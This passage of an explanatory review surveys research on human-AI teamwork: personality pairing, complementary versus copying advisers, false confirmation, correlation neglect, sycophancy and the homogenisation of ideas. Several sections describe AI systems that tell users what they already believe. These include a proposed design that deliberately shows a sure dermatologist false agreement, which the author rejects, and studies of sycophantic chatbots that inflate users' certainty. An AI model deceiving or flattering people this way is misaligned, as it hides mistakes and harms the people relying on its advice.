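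People may take steady advice as a sign of competence. Steady advice is also easier to match by accident, since a player may already plan to return to the same box. The peer-reviewed version, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025), also finds no preference for algorithms that matched players' own tendency to explore.

### Matching personalities

Companies already let users choose a chatbot's personality, so it would be useful to know whether one that matches their own works better. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) ran the largest experiment on this question. They measured openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism in 1,258 Americans. They then paired each person with a 2024 version of GPT-4o instructed to behave as if it were high or low on each trait, with the levels chosen at random.

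The pairs had 40 minutes to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The AI could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Another 1,168 people rated the 7,266 advertisements.

Three combinations did worst:

- extraverted people with a conscientious AI, whose ratings were lower by 0.39 standard deviations;
- conscientious people with an agreeable AI, lower by 0.29;
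- neurotic people with a conscientious AI, lower by 0.26.

These figures compare people at opposite ends of each scale, so the differences for most people would be smaller.

Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted AI, and conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious one. But people high in openness also wrote better text with a conscientious AI, and other mismatches made no difference. Ju and Aral conclude that similarity and difference are both too coarse to explain which pairings work.

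In the three worst combinations, the AI questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an AI low on the same trait. These differences might explain some of the drop in quality, but the researchers looked for them only after seeing the results.

The study is weak evidence about trust, which it didn't measure directly. Participants rated the teamwork afterwards, but no single pairing had a significant effect on those ratings after correction for the number of tests. The researchers also didn't tell participants until the end whether their partner was an AI.

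When Ju and Aral ran 1,152 of the advertisements on the social network X, the better ones attracted more interest. Text rated one standard deviation higher in quality was associated with a 7.0% higher click-through rate, and the same increase for images was associated with a cost per click that was 3.9%, or 30 cents, lower. From this they calculate that the worst pairing's loss of 0.39 standard deviations corresponds to a click-through rate about 2.7% lower. The field trial tested how quality affects clicks, so it isn't direct evidence that changing an AI's personality would raise the click-through rate by that much.

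Early signs suggest that people can feel well supported by an AI with different strengths. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Research note on AI as a partner*, an undated account of work in progress, describes experiments with over 700 managers in the United States and Britain. The managers named their main strength, such as technical or interpersonal skills, and used an AI that specialised in either that area or another. Those whose AI had a different speciality reported more support in filling skill gaps and found it no less familiar. The note also reports that they performed better, but gives no figures.

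### The price of disagreement

If people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them, an AI designed to correct them may lose the influence it needs to do so. Amin and colleagues calculate this effect using the model described earlier, in which a person keeps every judgement they feel sure of and otherwise follows the AI with probability 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of sure cases on which the AI disagrees with them.

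The pair's errors then have three parts:

errors = *S* + *A* + *d*(*P* − *A*)

*S* is the number of errors the person makes when sure. *A* and *P* are the numbers of errors that the AI and the person would each make alone on the cases where the person is unsure. The last part is what the pair loses when the person ignores the AI's better advice.

Suppose there are 100 sure and 100 unsure cases, and the person working alone gets 10 of the sure ones and 40 of the unsure ones wrong. The next table compares four hypothetical AI systems.

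| AI | Disagrees on sure cases | AI's errors on unsure cases | Pair's errors in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the person when they are sure | 0% | 35 | 10 + 35 + 0 = 45 |
| Complements the person | 50% | 10 | 10 + 10 + 15 = 35 |
| Compromise | 20% | 20 | 10 + 20 + 4 = 34 |
| Switches between copying and complementing | 0% | 10 | 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 |

The complementary AI gives much better advice than the compromise, but the person ignores half of it. The last part of the formula also means that disagreement adds more errors when the advice is better. Another 10 percentage points of disagreement would add three errors with the complementary AI and two with the compromise.

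Amin and colleagues simulate a college admissions committee that illustrates why one program may be unable to do both jobs. For applicants from privileged backgrounds, test scores count for 75% of the true measure of ability and school grades for 25%. For underprivileged applicants, the weights are reversed. The committee feels sure only about the privileged applicants.

An applicant with a test score of 0.8 and grades of 0.3 has an ability of 0.675 if privileged and 0.425 if underprivileged, and the pass mark is 0.5. A program that uses the same weights for everyone can't get both cases right. With equal weights, it calculates 0.55 and admits the applicant either way. If it gives test scores more weight to agree with the committee more often, it makes more mistakes about underprivileged applicants.

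Amin and colleagues prove a more general version of this for a simple kind of statistical model. If the two aims conflict, the accuracy lost for each small gain in agreement, on cases where the person is unsure, grows without limit as the program gets close to the best possible copy of the person. This loss also tends to be larger when people are less accurate in the cases they feel sure of.

The theorem doesn't rule out a more flexible single program. A program that could identify an applicant's group could use different weights for each group, and a large modern model might learn to do this by itself. The proposed solution is in effect such a program, in which one part learns to predict what the person will say when sure, and the other learns to give the correct answer when the person is unsure.

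Ideally, a switch would show the copying part's advice whenever the person felt sure. But it is hard to know how sure someone feels, so Amin and colleagues use whichever part has the higher confidence in its prediction. This works well only if the copying part usually has the higher confidence when the person is sure. The benefit over a single model should be largest when the person is sure in about half of cases and usually right in those cases.

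They tested the idea on photographs of five kinds of everyday object, such as petrol pumps and parachutes, and five breeds of dog. People tend to recognise the objects easily but mix up the breeds.

| AI | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Copies confident answers | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complements the person | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
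| Switches between copying and complementing | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The best pair was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the pair with standard AI. This difference of 6 percentage points is the paper's gain of "up to 9%", because 75.1 is about 9% more than 69.1. People alone were right 65.1% of the time, so the result is augmentation, but it isn't synergy because the switching AI did better without the person. The pair whose AI only copied confident answers did worse than people alone.

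The researchers tested these AI systems with simulated people, using accuracy and confidence data from 4,644 real judgements of 500 photographs. They programmed the simulated people to follow the reliance rule, so the experiment can't test whether real people follow it. Lu and Yin's first experiment supports the rule, but their second suggests that it stops applying once people know how accurate an AI is. In the simulation study, the researchers also stopped training each AI system early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for the person to contribute.

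### Agreeing with someone who is wrong

The switching AI will sometimes confirm a person's mistake. Suppose a dermatologist feels sure that a mole is harmless, but the complementary part of the program finds signs of melanoma. If the switch works as intended, the dermatologist sees only the copying part's answer, "harmless". This is deliberate sycophancy, even if its purpose is to make the dermatologist more willing to accept help with other patients.

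In the model, such agreement does no harm because people who feel sure never change their minds, so the dermatologist would have sent the patient home anyway. Real people are less stubborn, and a warning might have led the dermatologist to look again. Fogliato and colleagues' result also suggests that false agreement could make the dermatologist more confident in the mistake.

In the invented example with 200 cases, suppose an honest AI always gives the right answer when the person feels sure, so it contradicts them only on their 10 mistakes. The disagreement rate is then 10%, and the person ignores a tenth of its advice on unsure cases. The pair makes 10 + 10 + 3 = 23 errors, compared with 20 for the AI that always agrees. If the honest AI's warnings persuade the person to correct 3 of their 10 confident mistakes, the total falls to 20, the same as with the AI that always agrees. If they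 correct more, the honest AI is the better partner.

Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study followed more than a third of the correct advice that contradicted their answers, although they were probably less sure of many of those answers. A real AI would also sometimes disagree with people who were right, which would add to the drawbacks of honesty. Even so, false agreement seems to bring little benefit when people are usually right about the things they feel sure of. When they are often wrong about those things, false agreement does more harm because it hides more mistakes.

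False agreement is also hard to justify to the person receiving it. The dermatologist takes "harmless" as a second opinion about the mole, but the program is predicting the dermatologist's own opinion. If the clinic explained this, the agreement would no longer be a reason to trust the program, so the method depends on users not understanding what they see. I don't think that is acceptable in medicine, or anywhere else a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

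A more honest way to earn trust is to tell people how accurate the AI has been. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that this may stop them from relying on agreement. The AI could also stay silent when the person is sure and its own evidence is weak, and speak up when it has strong evidence of a mistake.

### Complementing people or handing over cases

Ordinary training gives every mistake the same weight, while training an AI to complement people gives more weight to mistakes where people need help. In one version, Amin and colleagues weight each mistake by 1 minus the person's confidence. If a person is 90% confident about a photograph of a parachute and 40% confident about one of a terrier, a mistake about the terrier counts six times as much. The AI may then do worse on parachutes, but the person can recognise those anyway.

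Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar's *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) belongs to this line of research. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues discuss it together with work on "learning to defer", in which a program decides the cases it is confident about and hands the rest to a person. The two ideas fit together well because a program that can identify the cases people handle well can concentrate on the others. But a person still has to be persuaded to accept a complementary adviser's answer, while a program that defers makes some decisions itself.

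In the example with 200 cases, suppose the AI decides the 100 that the person finds hard and the person decides the other 100. Each makes 10 errors, so the total is 20, the same as with the switching AI. The person doesn't have to decide case by case whether to trust the AI, and nothing rewards the AI for flattery. This kind of division also worked in the experiment described earlier, in which people and an AI shared out images.

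But the person loses control over half the cases and can't correct the AI's mistakes in them. A doctor or judge who is responsible for the outcome may not accept this. Many participants in Park and colleagues' study refused to let any AI act for them, even one that shared their values.

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person is better at it than the AI. An AI usually hands over the cases where its confidence is lowest. If people find the same cases hard, the person is likely to get them wrong too. The AI therefore needs to estimate the person's accuracy on each kind of case as well as its own.

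A clinic could combine the two methods by having a program clear the plainly harmless moles and sending the rest to a dermatologist with the program's assessment. The dermatologist would have more time for the difficult cases, but would still have to decide when to rely on that assessment.

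## Over-reliance when partners share the same mistakes

When an AI repeats a doctor's mistake, the doctor has no disagreement to prompt a second look and may become more confident than before. The narrow count of over-reliance excludes these shared mistakes, so studies that use it can miss the main danger of a like-minded partner.

### False confirmation

Medical researchers use the term false confirmation for cases where an AI's wrong advice supports a person's wrong judgement. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them changed a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and these false confirmations made up two thirds of all errors. In the melanoma study described earlier, false confirmations made up 131 of 413 wrong final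 diagnoses, or 32%.

Such counts don't show that the AI caused the errors, since people might have made the same mistakes alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which doctors saw an AI's suggested diagnosis with others in which the AI ran hidden in the background. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see its suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they couldn't. Most of the matching errors would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the 16-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

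False confirmation takes away a chance of correction, which is easier to see when a second adviser has the right answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players over 24 matches. Each team had up to three people and two AI agents, which it picked from a pool of 16 built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the bonus rounds, the people first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw both agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a short explanation, and gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team answered nitrogen. One agent then gave carbon with 93% confidence and the other gave nitrogen with 87%, and the team kept nitrogen, which was correct.

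When a team was wrong and one agent repeated its mistake while the other had the right answer, the team missed the correct advice in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). When neither agent backed the team's wrong answer, teams missed correct advice in only 2% of 967 cases. The 31 cases were about 3% of the total but accounted for roughly half of the missed corrections. Within those 31, teams that felt sure missed the right answer more often (17 of 21 cases) than teams that felt unsure (3 of 10).

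Siding with two against one is sensible if all three are about equally reliable and make unrelated mistakes. The teams erred by counting the agreeing agent as a separate vote, when the same misleading clue may have fooled both the team and the agent. But confirmation may not explain the whole gap. Gor and colleagues didn't choose at random which answers an agent would confirm, and a wrong answer that occurs to both people and an AI is probably more tempting than most.

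These teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 77.6% for someone who always picked the better of the two agents. The question writers had looked for topics on which people and AI struggle with different things, which probably kept shared mistakes rare. Teams whose agents thought more alike would have shared mistakes more often.

Agreement can also influence numerical estimates, where errors vary in size. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. When experts' first estimates were wrong and the AI's was more than 15 percentage points away from theirs, they gave it slightly less weight than their own (0.43 against 0.47). When the AI's estimate was closer to theirs and wrong in the same direction, they gave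 it much more weight than their own (0.60 against 0.25) and felt more confident.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Rosbach and colleagues kept close cases only if the final estimate was also wrong in the same direction, but they didn't apply that filter to distant cases. It is also hard to separate the influence of two nearly identical estimates. A ten-second time limit made experts rely on the AI more overall but weakened the link between reliance and agreement, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

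### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect, or treating shared evidence as independent, can make people less accurate as well as too confident.

Suppose that a nurse takes four independent blood pressure readings, each with an error variance of 1. The average of the four has an error variance of 0.25. An AI now reports an estimate of its own, which is really just a copy of the first reading. The nurse takes it for a fifth reading and averages all five numbers. The first reading now counts twice and the others once, so the variance is

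(2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 5² = 7/25 = 0.28

The estimate got worse, even though the AI told the nurse nothing false. The nurse believes it improved, because five independent readings would have a variance of 0.20.

When a doctor and an AI share the same mistakes, their agreement can make the doctor far too confident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do so on independent evidence, it rises to 83.1%. But if the AI always flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, because both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, the chance remains 6.5%. A doctor who ignores this correlation would put the chance at 83.1% and start treating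 someone who is very likely healthy.

The paper, written by Saurabh Amin, Daniel Huttenlocher, Asuman Ozdaglar and others, mostly at MIT, generalises the nurse's problem. The person and the AI each know some of the available pieces of evidence, and the overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's pieces that the person already has. If every piece is equally informative, the person and the AI have N pieces between them when shared ones count twice, and S of these are shared, then a person who ignores the overlap gets a variance of

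(N + 2S) / N²

The nurse's case has N = 5 and S = 1. In the next table, the nurse still has four readings, but the AI varies. "Careful" means the nurse knows how much the two estimates overlap and weights them as well as possible.

| AI's readings | Shared with the nurse | Nurse alone | AI alone | Pair, ignoring overlap | Pair, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.280 | 0.250 |
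| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.222 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.167 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.081 |

In the first row the AI makes the nurse's estimate worse, but in the second it helps. In the last two rows the nurse would do better to accept the AI's estimate unchanged. A careful nurse could still improve slightly on the strongest AI, which lacks one of the four readings, but counting the shared readings twice removes this advantage.

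The full model includes background knowledge, such as how common a disease is. Double counting does more harm in this model because it moves the person too far from what they knew at the start. The thresholds below follow from the paper's formulas, assuming that a person's evidence about a case is exactly as informative as their background knowledge. The AI's strength is measured as a multiple of the person's.

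| Overlap | Person alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

If the human already has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI does harm, and only stronger AIs within a fairly narrow range help. At 85% overlap, the pair never does better than the better partner alone. For example, when the partners are equally strong, each has an average squared error of 0.50 alone, and together they have 0.52.

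Someone who understood the overlap would avoid all of this, because seeing the AI's estimate could never make them do worse. More generally, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues define the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly. They conclude that whenever there is some overlap, a sufficiently strong AI will do better alone, but this assumes that people never learn to use its advice better. The model also measures only accuracy, so it can't show who ought to decide.

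### What radiologists do with an AI's prediction

The best-known evidence of correlation neglect in human-AI pairs comes from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Radiologists assessed cases with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions didn't do so consistently. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues note that the predictions made diagnoses worse for some kinds of case.

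Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who correctly combined their own information with the AI's. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to both. A researcher interviewed by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy suggests teaching people to reason about probabilities or building tools that allow for this bias.

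Distrusting the AI partly offsets the error of counting shared evidence twice. If the nurse gives the AI's copied reading only half the weight of a real one, the variance is 0.26 instead of 0.28. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT group, adds this kind of distrust to the model. For yes-or-no questions, a weak AI can reduce the accuracy of someone who ignores overlap and trusts it fully once the overlap exceeds 50%. If that person gives the AI half the proper weight, the threshold rises to 75%. Teaching people to trust an AI more could therefore make them less accurate if they still count shared evidence twice.

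Kong and colleagues tested their model on 2,199 multiple-choice answers in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, taken from an existing dataset. The 315 participants had first answered alone and then seen a response from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82% after they saw the AI's response, though they gave it only about 28% of the weight they should have. People with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. People with Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone.

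The test supports the part of the model about distrust but provides little evidence about correlation neglect. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so there was little shared evidence to count twice. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data rule out the possibility that people ignore overlap completely, but they don't show how much of it people notice.

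WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release, nevertheless focuses mostly on the danger of overlap. Co-author Amine Bennouna describes an AI that repeats your thinking as "just an echo chamber". The release adds that overlap hurts performance more when the AI is more capable. In the model, this is true only of weak AI systems. As the AI gets stronger, the harm first grows, then shrinks and finally becomes a benefit, unless the overlap is complete.

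### An AI that merely agrees

An AI can also repeat your mistakes because you told it what you think, which is called sycophancy. If a dermatologist uploads a photograph of a mole and writes "this looks harmless to me, do you agree?", the program may say yes whatever the photograph shows. A dermatologist who only asks what the photograph shows may still get the same wrong answer they had in mind, because the program learned from images that colleagues had labelled, but that answer is at least based on the photograph.

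Both make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The next table compares four hypothetical AI systems. The first two each get 90 right. The third would also get 90 right if it didn't repeat the person's answer half the time.

| AI | Agrees with the person | Person is right when it agrees | Person's 20 mistakes that it contradicts |
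|---|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 74 times | 97% | 18 |
| Makes mistakes only where the person does | 90 times | 89% | 10 |
| Repeats the person's answer half the time | 87 times | 87% | 9 |
| Always repeats the person's answer | 100 times | 80% | 0 |

Someone who assumes every AI is the first kind will feel 97% sure whenever it agrees. The half-sycophantic AI and the like-minded AI look almost the same to the user, but they need different treatment. Hiding your opinion makes the half-sycophantic AI behave like the first kind, but it doesn't affect the like-minded one, which would have given the same answer anyway. You can tell them apart by asking again in a new conversation and claiming to hold the opposite view, since only the sycophantic AI should change its answer.

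Experiments on sycophancy have mostly concerned personal and political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, who in one experiment discussed a real conflict from their own lives. A sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted it more and rated its responses more highly.

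*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People thought the sycophantic chatbot was unbiased and the challenging one was highly biased. The increase in certainty came mainly from the chatbot's one-sided facts, while its validation made people enjoy the conversation. A chatbot that stopped complimenting its users could therefore still make them overconfident if it still presented one-sided facts.

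These questions have no agreed right answers, so the experiments show a change in confidence but can't show a loss of accuracy. They also show how hard it is for users to notice the problem. When people lack better information, they tend to judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, which leads them to rate a flatterer as their best source.

### Unfamiliar mistakes

People can also trust an AI too much when it differs from them, because they don't know what its mistakes look like. A radiologist knows how a tired colleague misses a small nodule, but may not know why a program would flag a healthy lung.

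Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals who would have done better alone. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 pilot study, radiologists looked at eight chest X-rays that a manipulated AI wrongly called abnormal. They raised false alarms in 51% of these cases without the AI and in up to 86% with it. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing invented AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their rate of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while their confidence rose by 5.7.

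Over-reliance is most dangerous when people have no answer of their own. In about half the cases in the trivia tournament, teams had no answer or weren't confident in theirs. They then adopted an agent's answer 96% of the time, but the AI was right in only 73% of these cases. Judging the explanations gave them limited protection. They tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, although these features were only weakly related to whether the answer was right.

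Still, it isn't clear that unfamiliar mistakes are harder to spot in general. Participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study followed wrong advice less often when it came from programs that failed on easy cases. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared an AI that missed cases of a disease with one that raised false alarms, and found no evidence that people followed one more than the other. However, the participants were non-experts, who may not have cared which kind of mistake the AI made. The risk seems to depend on whether users know enough to recognise a mistake. If they do, a dissimilar AI has an advantage, because its wrong advice will clash with their own answer and give them a reason to check. Otherwise, similar and dissimilar AIs are about equally dangerous.

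### Deciding first and slowing down

The simplest remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This records their first judgement and protects it from the AI's influence. But the trivia teams, the pathologists and the clinicians in the melanoma study all answered first and still kept many mistakes that an AI had confirmed. Committing early ensures that the person and the AI judge separately, but it doesn't give them separate evidence. If the AI is sycophantic, committing early helps only if people also don't tell the AI their answer.

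People who have already committed to an answer may also become stubborn. In Kong and colleagues' analysis, people gave the AI far too little weight, but all of them had answered first, so we can't tell from it whether answering first was the reason.

Other remedies force people to reflect, for example by making them wait for the AI's advice or request it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, which is a problem if they can switch to another product. The measures also worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may have needed them less.

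Friction might do less damage if the AI applied it only when people are too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this on laypeople answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing written cases. Participants worked through 30 problems, learned the right answer after each, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

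In the science task, a compulsory ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance among people whose trust was 9 or 10. A message telling distrustful users that the AI was thinking, which was meant to increase their reliance, didn't make them accept more good advice. This approach also requires measuring how much people trust the system. The researchers couldn't predict trust well enough from behaviour, so they had the system ask people after every problem.

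Warnings take less effort, and *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that they made people less likely to take on an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. In the chest X-ray study, radiologists raised slightly fewer false alarms when they knew that the AI's result would be deleted from the patient's file (80.5% against 86.0%), possibly because they worried less about having to justify disagreeing with it. The rate was still far above the 51% without an AI.

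### Arguing the other side

An AI can also give reasons why its own advice might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason showed people such counter-explanations when their trust was high. Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%, and final decisions became 8% to 20% more accurate. Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users who always saw them did worse than those who never did.

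Constant doubt does harm because most advice is good. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements with its user, and counter-arguments to its advice make the user reject a tenth of the good advice and a tenth of the bad advice they would otherwise have followed. A user who would have followed all of the advice avoids 3 mistakes but makes 7 new ones. Unless the counter-arguments are considerably more persuasive when the AI is wrong, they only replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

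Many people are already too sceptical of AI advice. In Kong and colleagues' data, people who used GPT-4o switched to its answer in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule based on their confidence and the AI's record on each question would have switched in 92% and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the same rule would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because people could see flaws in the weaker model's reasoning that the rule didn't account for. Explanations don't reliably stop people from rejecting correct advice. Wies and colleagues report that clinicians in the melanoma study rejected correct advice in 170 of 359 cases when they saw only the program's verdict, and in 160 when they also saw an explanation.

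Tests of these remedies also have a gap for like-minded partners. Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance only when the person and the AI started with different answers, because people who already agreed with the AI almost always kept their answer. But false confirmation occurs when both start with the same answer. A counter-explanation might be most useful in those cases, but their results don't show whether it would be.

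An AI arguing against a shared mistake may have no new evidence to offer. If the doctor and the program both think a mole is harmless because it looks harmless in the photograph, they need different evidence, such as a biopsy or an earlier picture of the same mole, because a better argument about the photograph won't help much. But getting this evidence every time they agree would be expensive. In the melanoma study, the clinicians' first diagnosis matched the program's in 1,003 cases, and 853 of those diagnoses were right. A clinic that checked every agreement would confirm nearly six correct diagnoses for each shared mistake it found, so it would have to save these checks for the patients most likely to have a missed melanoma.

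An AI can also avoid false confirmation by giving advice less often. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes an experiment by Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin in which people made 25 simulated hiring decisions. Those whose algorithm gave advice only when they were likely to be unsure or wrong decided more accurately than those who always got its prediction and those who got no advice. But such an algorithm has to predict where people go wrong, and users who learn how it works may start to treat a lack of advice as agreement.

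## How working with AI makes people more alike

People pick up an AI's judgements and words as they use it, so a person and an AI that made different mistakes at first may end up making the same ones. When many people use the same few AI systems, they can also become more alike.

### Learning an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how a small bias passed from people to an AI and back. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

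The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If the faces barely help predict people's answers, a program can do best by favouring the more common answer. When the researchers trained the same kind of program on random answers, of which 53% were "more sad", it classified every group of faces as "more sad". When they trained it on correct answers and changed only 3% of them, its bias stayed at 3%.

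New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an answer, saw another answer and could then change their own. The other answers came either from the program or from people, who chose "more sad" about 55% of the time. The researchers told some participants the truth about where these answers came from and misled others. The last two columns show participants' first answers, before they saw the other answer for that group of faces.

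| Source of the other answers | What participants were told | Switched when the other answer differed | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 51% | 61% |
| AI | Person | 17% | 51% | 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49% | 55% |
| People | Person | 11% | 51% on average | no clear change |

People who knowingly worked with the AI moved about three quarters of the way from their original rate to the AI's. This was partly because the AI had a stronger bias and partly because it was labelled as an AI. Even answers from other people had more influence when participants thought an AI had given them.

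This is a problem for the advice to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, because these participants always did so and their first answers still took on the AI's bias. However, the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts.

Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a similar effect on social judgements. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants saw six faces at a time and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

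### An AI's words in human conversation

An AI's wording can also spread to conversations it isn't part of. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people answer customer complaints with ChatGPT's help. The AI wrote warmly for some and formally for others, so "sorry" was common in the warm version and "regarding" in the formal one. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used.

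People naturally repeat words that belong to the task. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many words in each remark matched what the participant's own AI had written and how many matched what the other version had written. The averages were 3.00 and 2.79, a difference of about one word in every five remarks. The effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 20 teams solved a puzzle while a voice assistant played recorded hints. Teams adopted some of its terms and talked more about whatever it had just mentioned, although most participants didn't consider it a member of the team. How much the teams agreed about strategy also varied with the kind of assistant they had. But every team had an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether teams would have agreed more or less without one.

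These experiments measured wording, attention and agreement about the task, but not whether people made the same mistakes. Some of this convergence may be useful because teams need common terms to coordinate. It does more harm if the AI's terms also determine which possibilities a team considers.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing at first who had used AI.

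Writers who could get five ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated 8% more novel and 9% more useful. Readers judged usefulness by how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. The gains were largest for writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test and small for the highest scorers.

But stories by people with access to AI were more similar to each other. The researchers measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a program uses to represent a text's meaning. On a similarity scale up to 100, stories were 0.9 points closer to the average of the others when writers could get one idea from AI, and 0.7 points closer when they could get five. These increases were about a tenth of the 8-point range of scores among stories written without AI. Embeddings reflect both ideas and wording, so we can't tell from this result how much of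 the similarity came from each.

AI can help each person but harm the group. Suppose ten people are looking for a new product, and their company needs only one idea that works. Without AI, each person has a different idea with a 10% chance of working. With AI, each idea has a 15% chance, but several people may have the same one. If the group has *k* different ideas and each works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

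| | Different ideas among ten people | Each person's chance | Group's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| With AI | 10 | 15% | 80% |
| With AI | 7 | 15% | 68% |
| With AI | 4 | 15% | 48% |
| With AI | 1 | 15% | 15% |

With AI, the group is better off only if it still has at least seven different ideas. Yet each person has a reason to use AI, because it raises their own chance to 15% whatever the others do. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

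Whether similarity is a problem depends on what the group needs. In every row with AI, an average of 1.5 people have an idea that works, compared with 1 person without it. Ten teachers who each need a story for their own class can all benefit, even if their stories are similar. Similarity is a bigger problem for a company that needs one breakthrough or a publisher that wants ten distinct books.

### Different models, similar answers

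The ten people could try to avoid this by using different AI models, but that helps only if the models differ enough. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model and used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Answers from the same model averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The averages for pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

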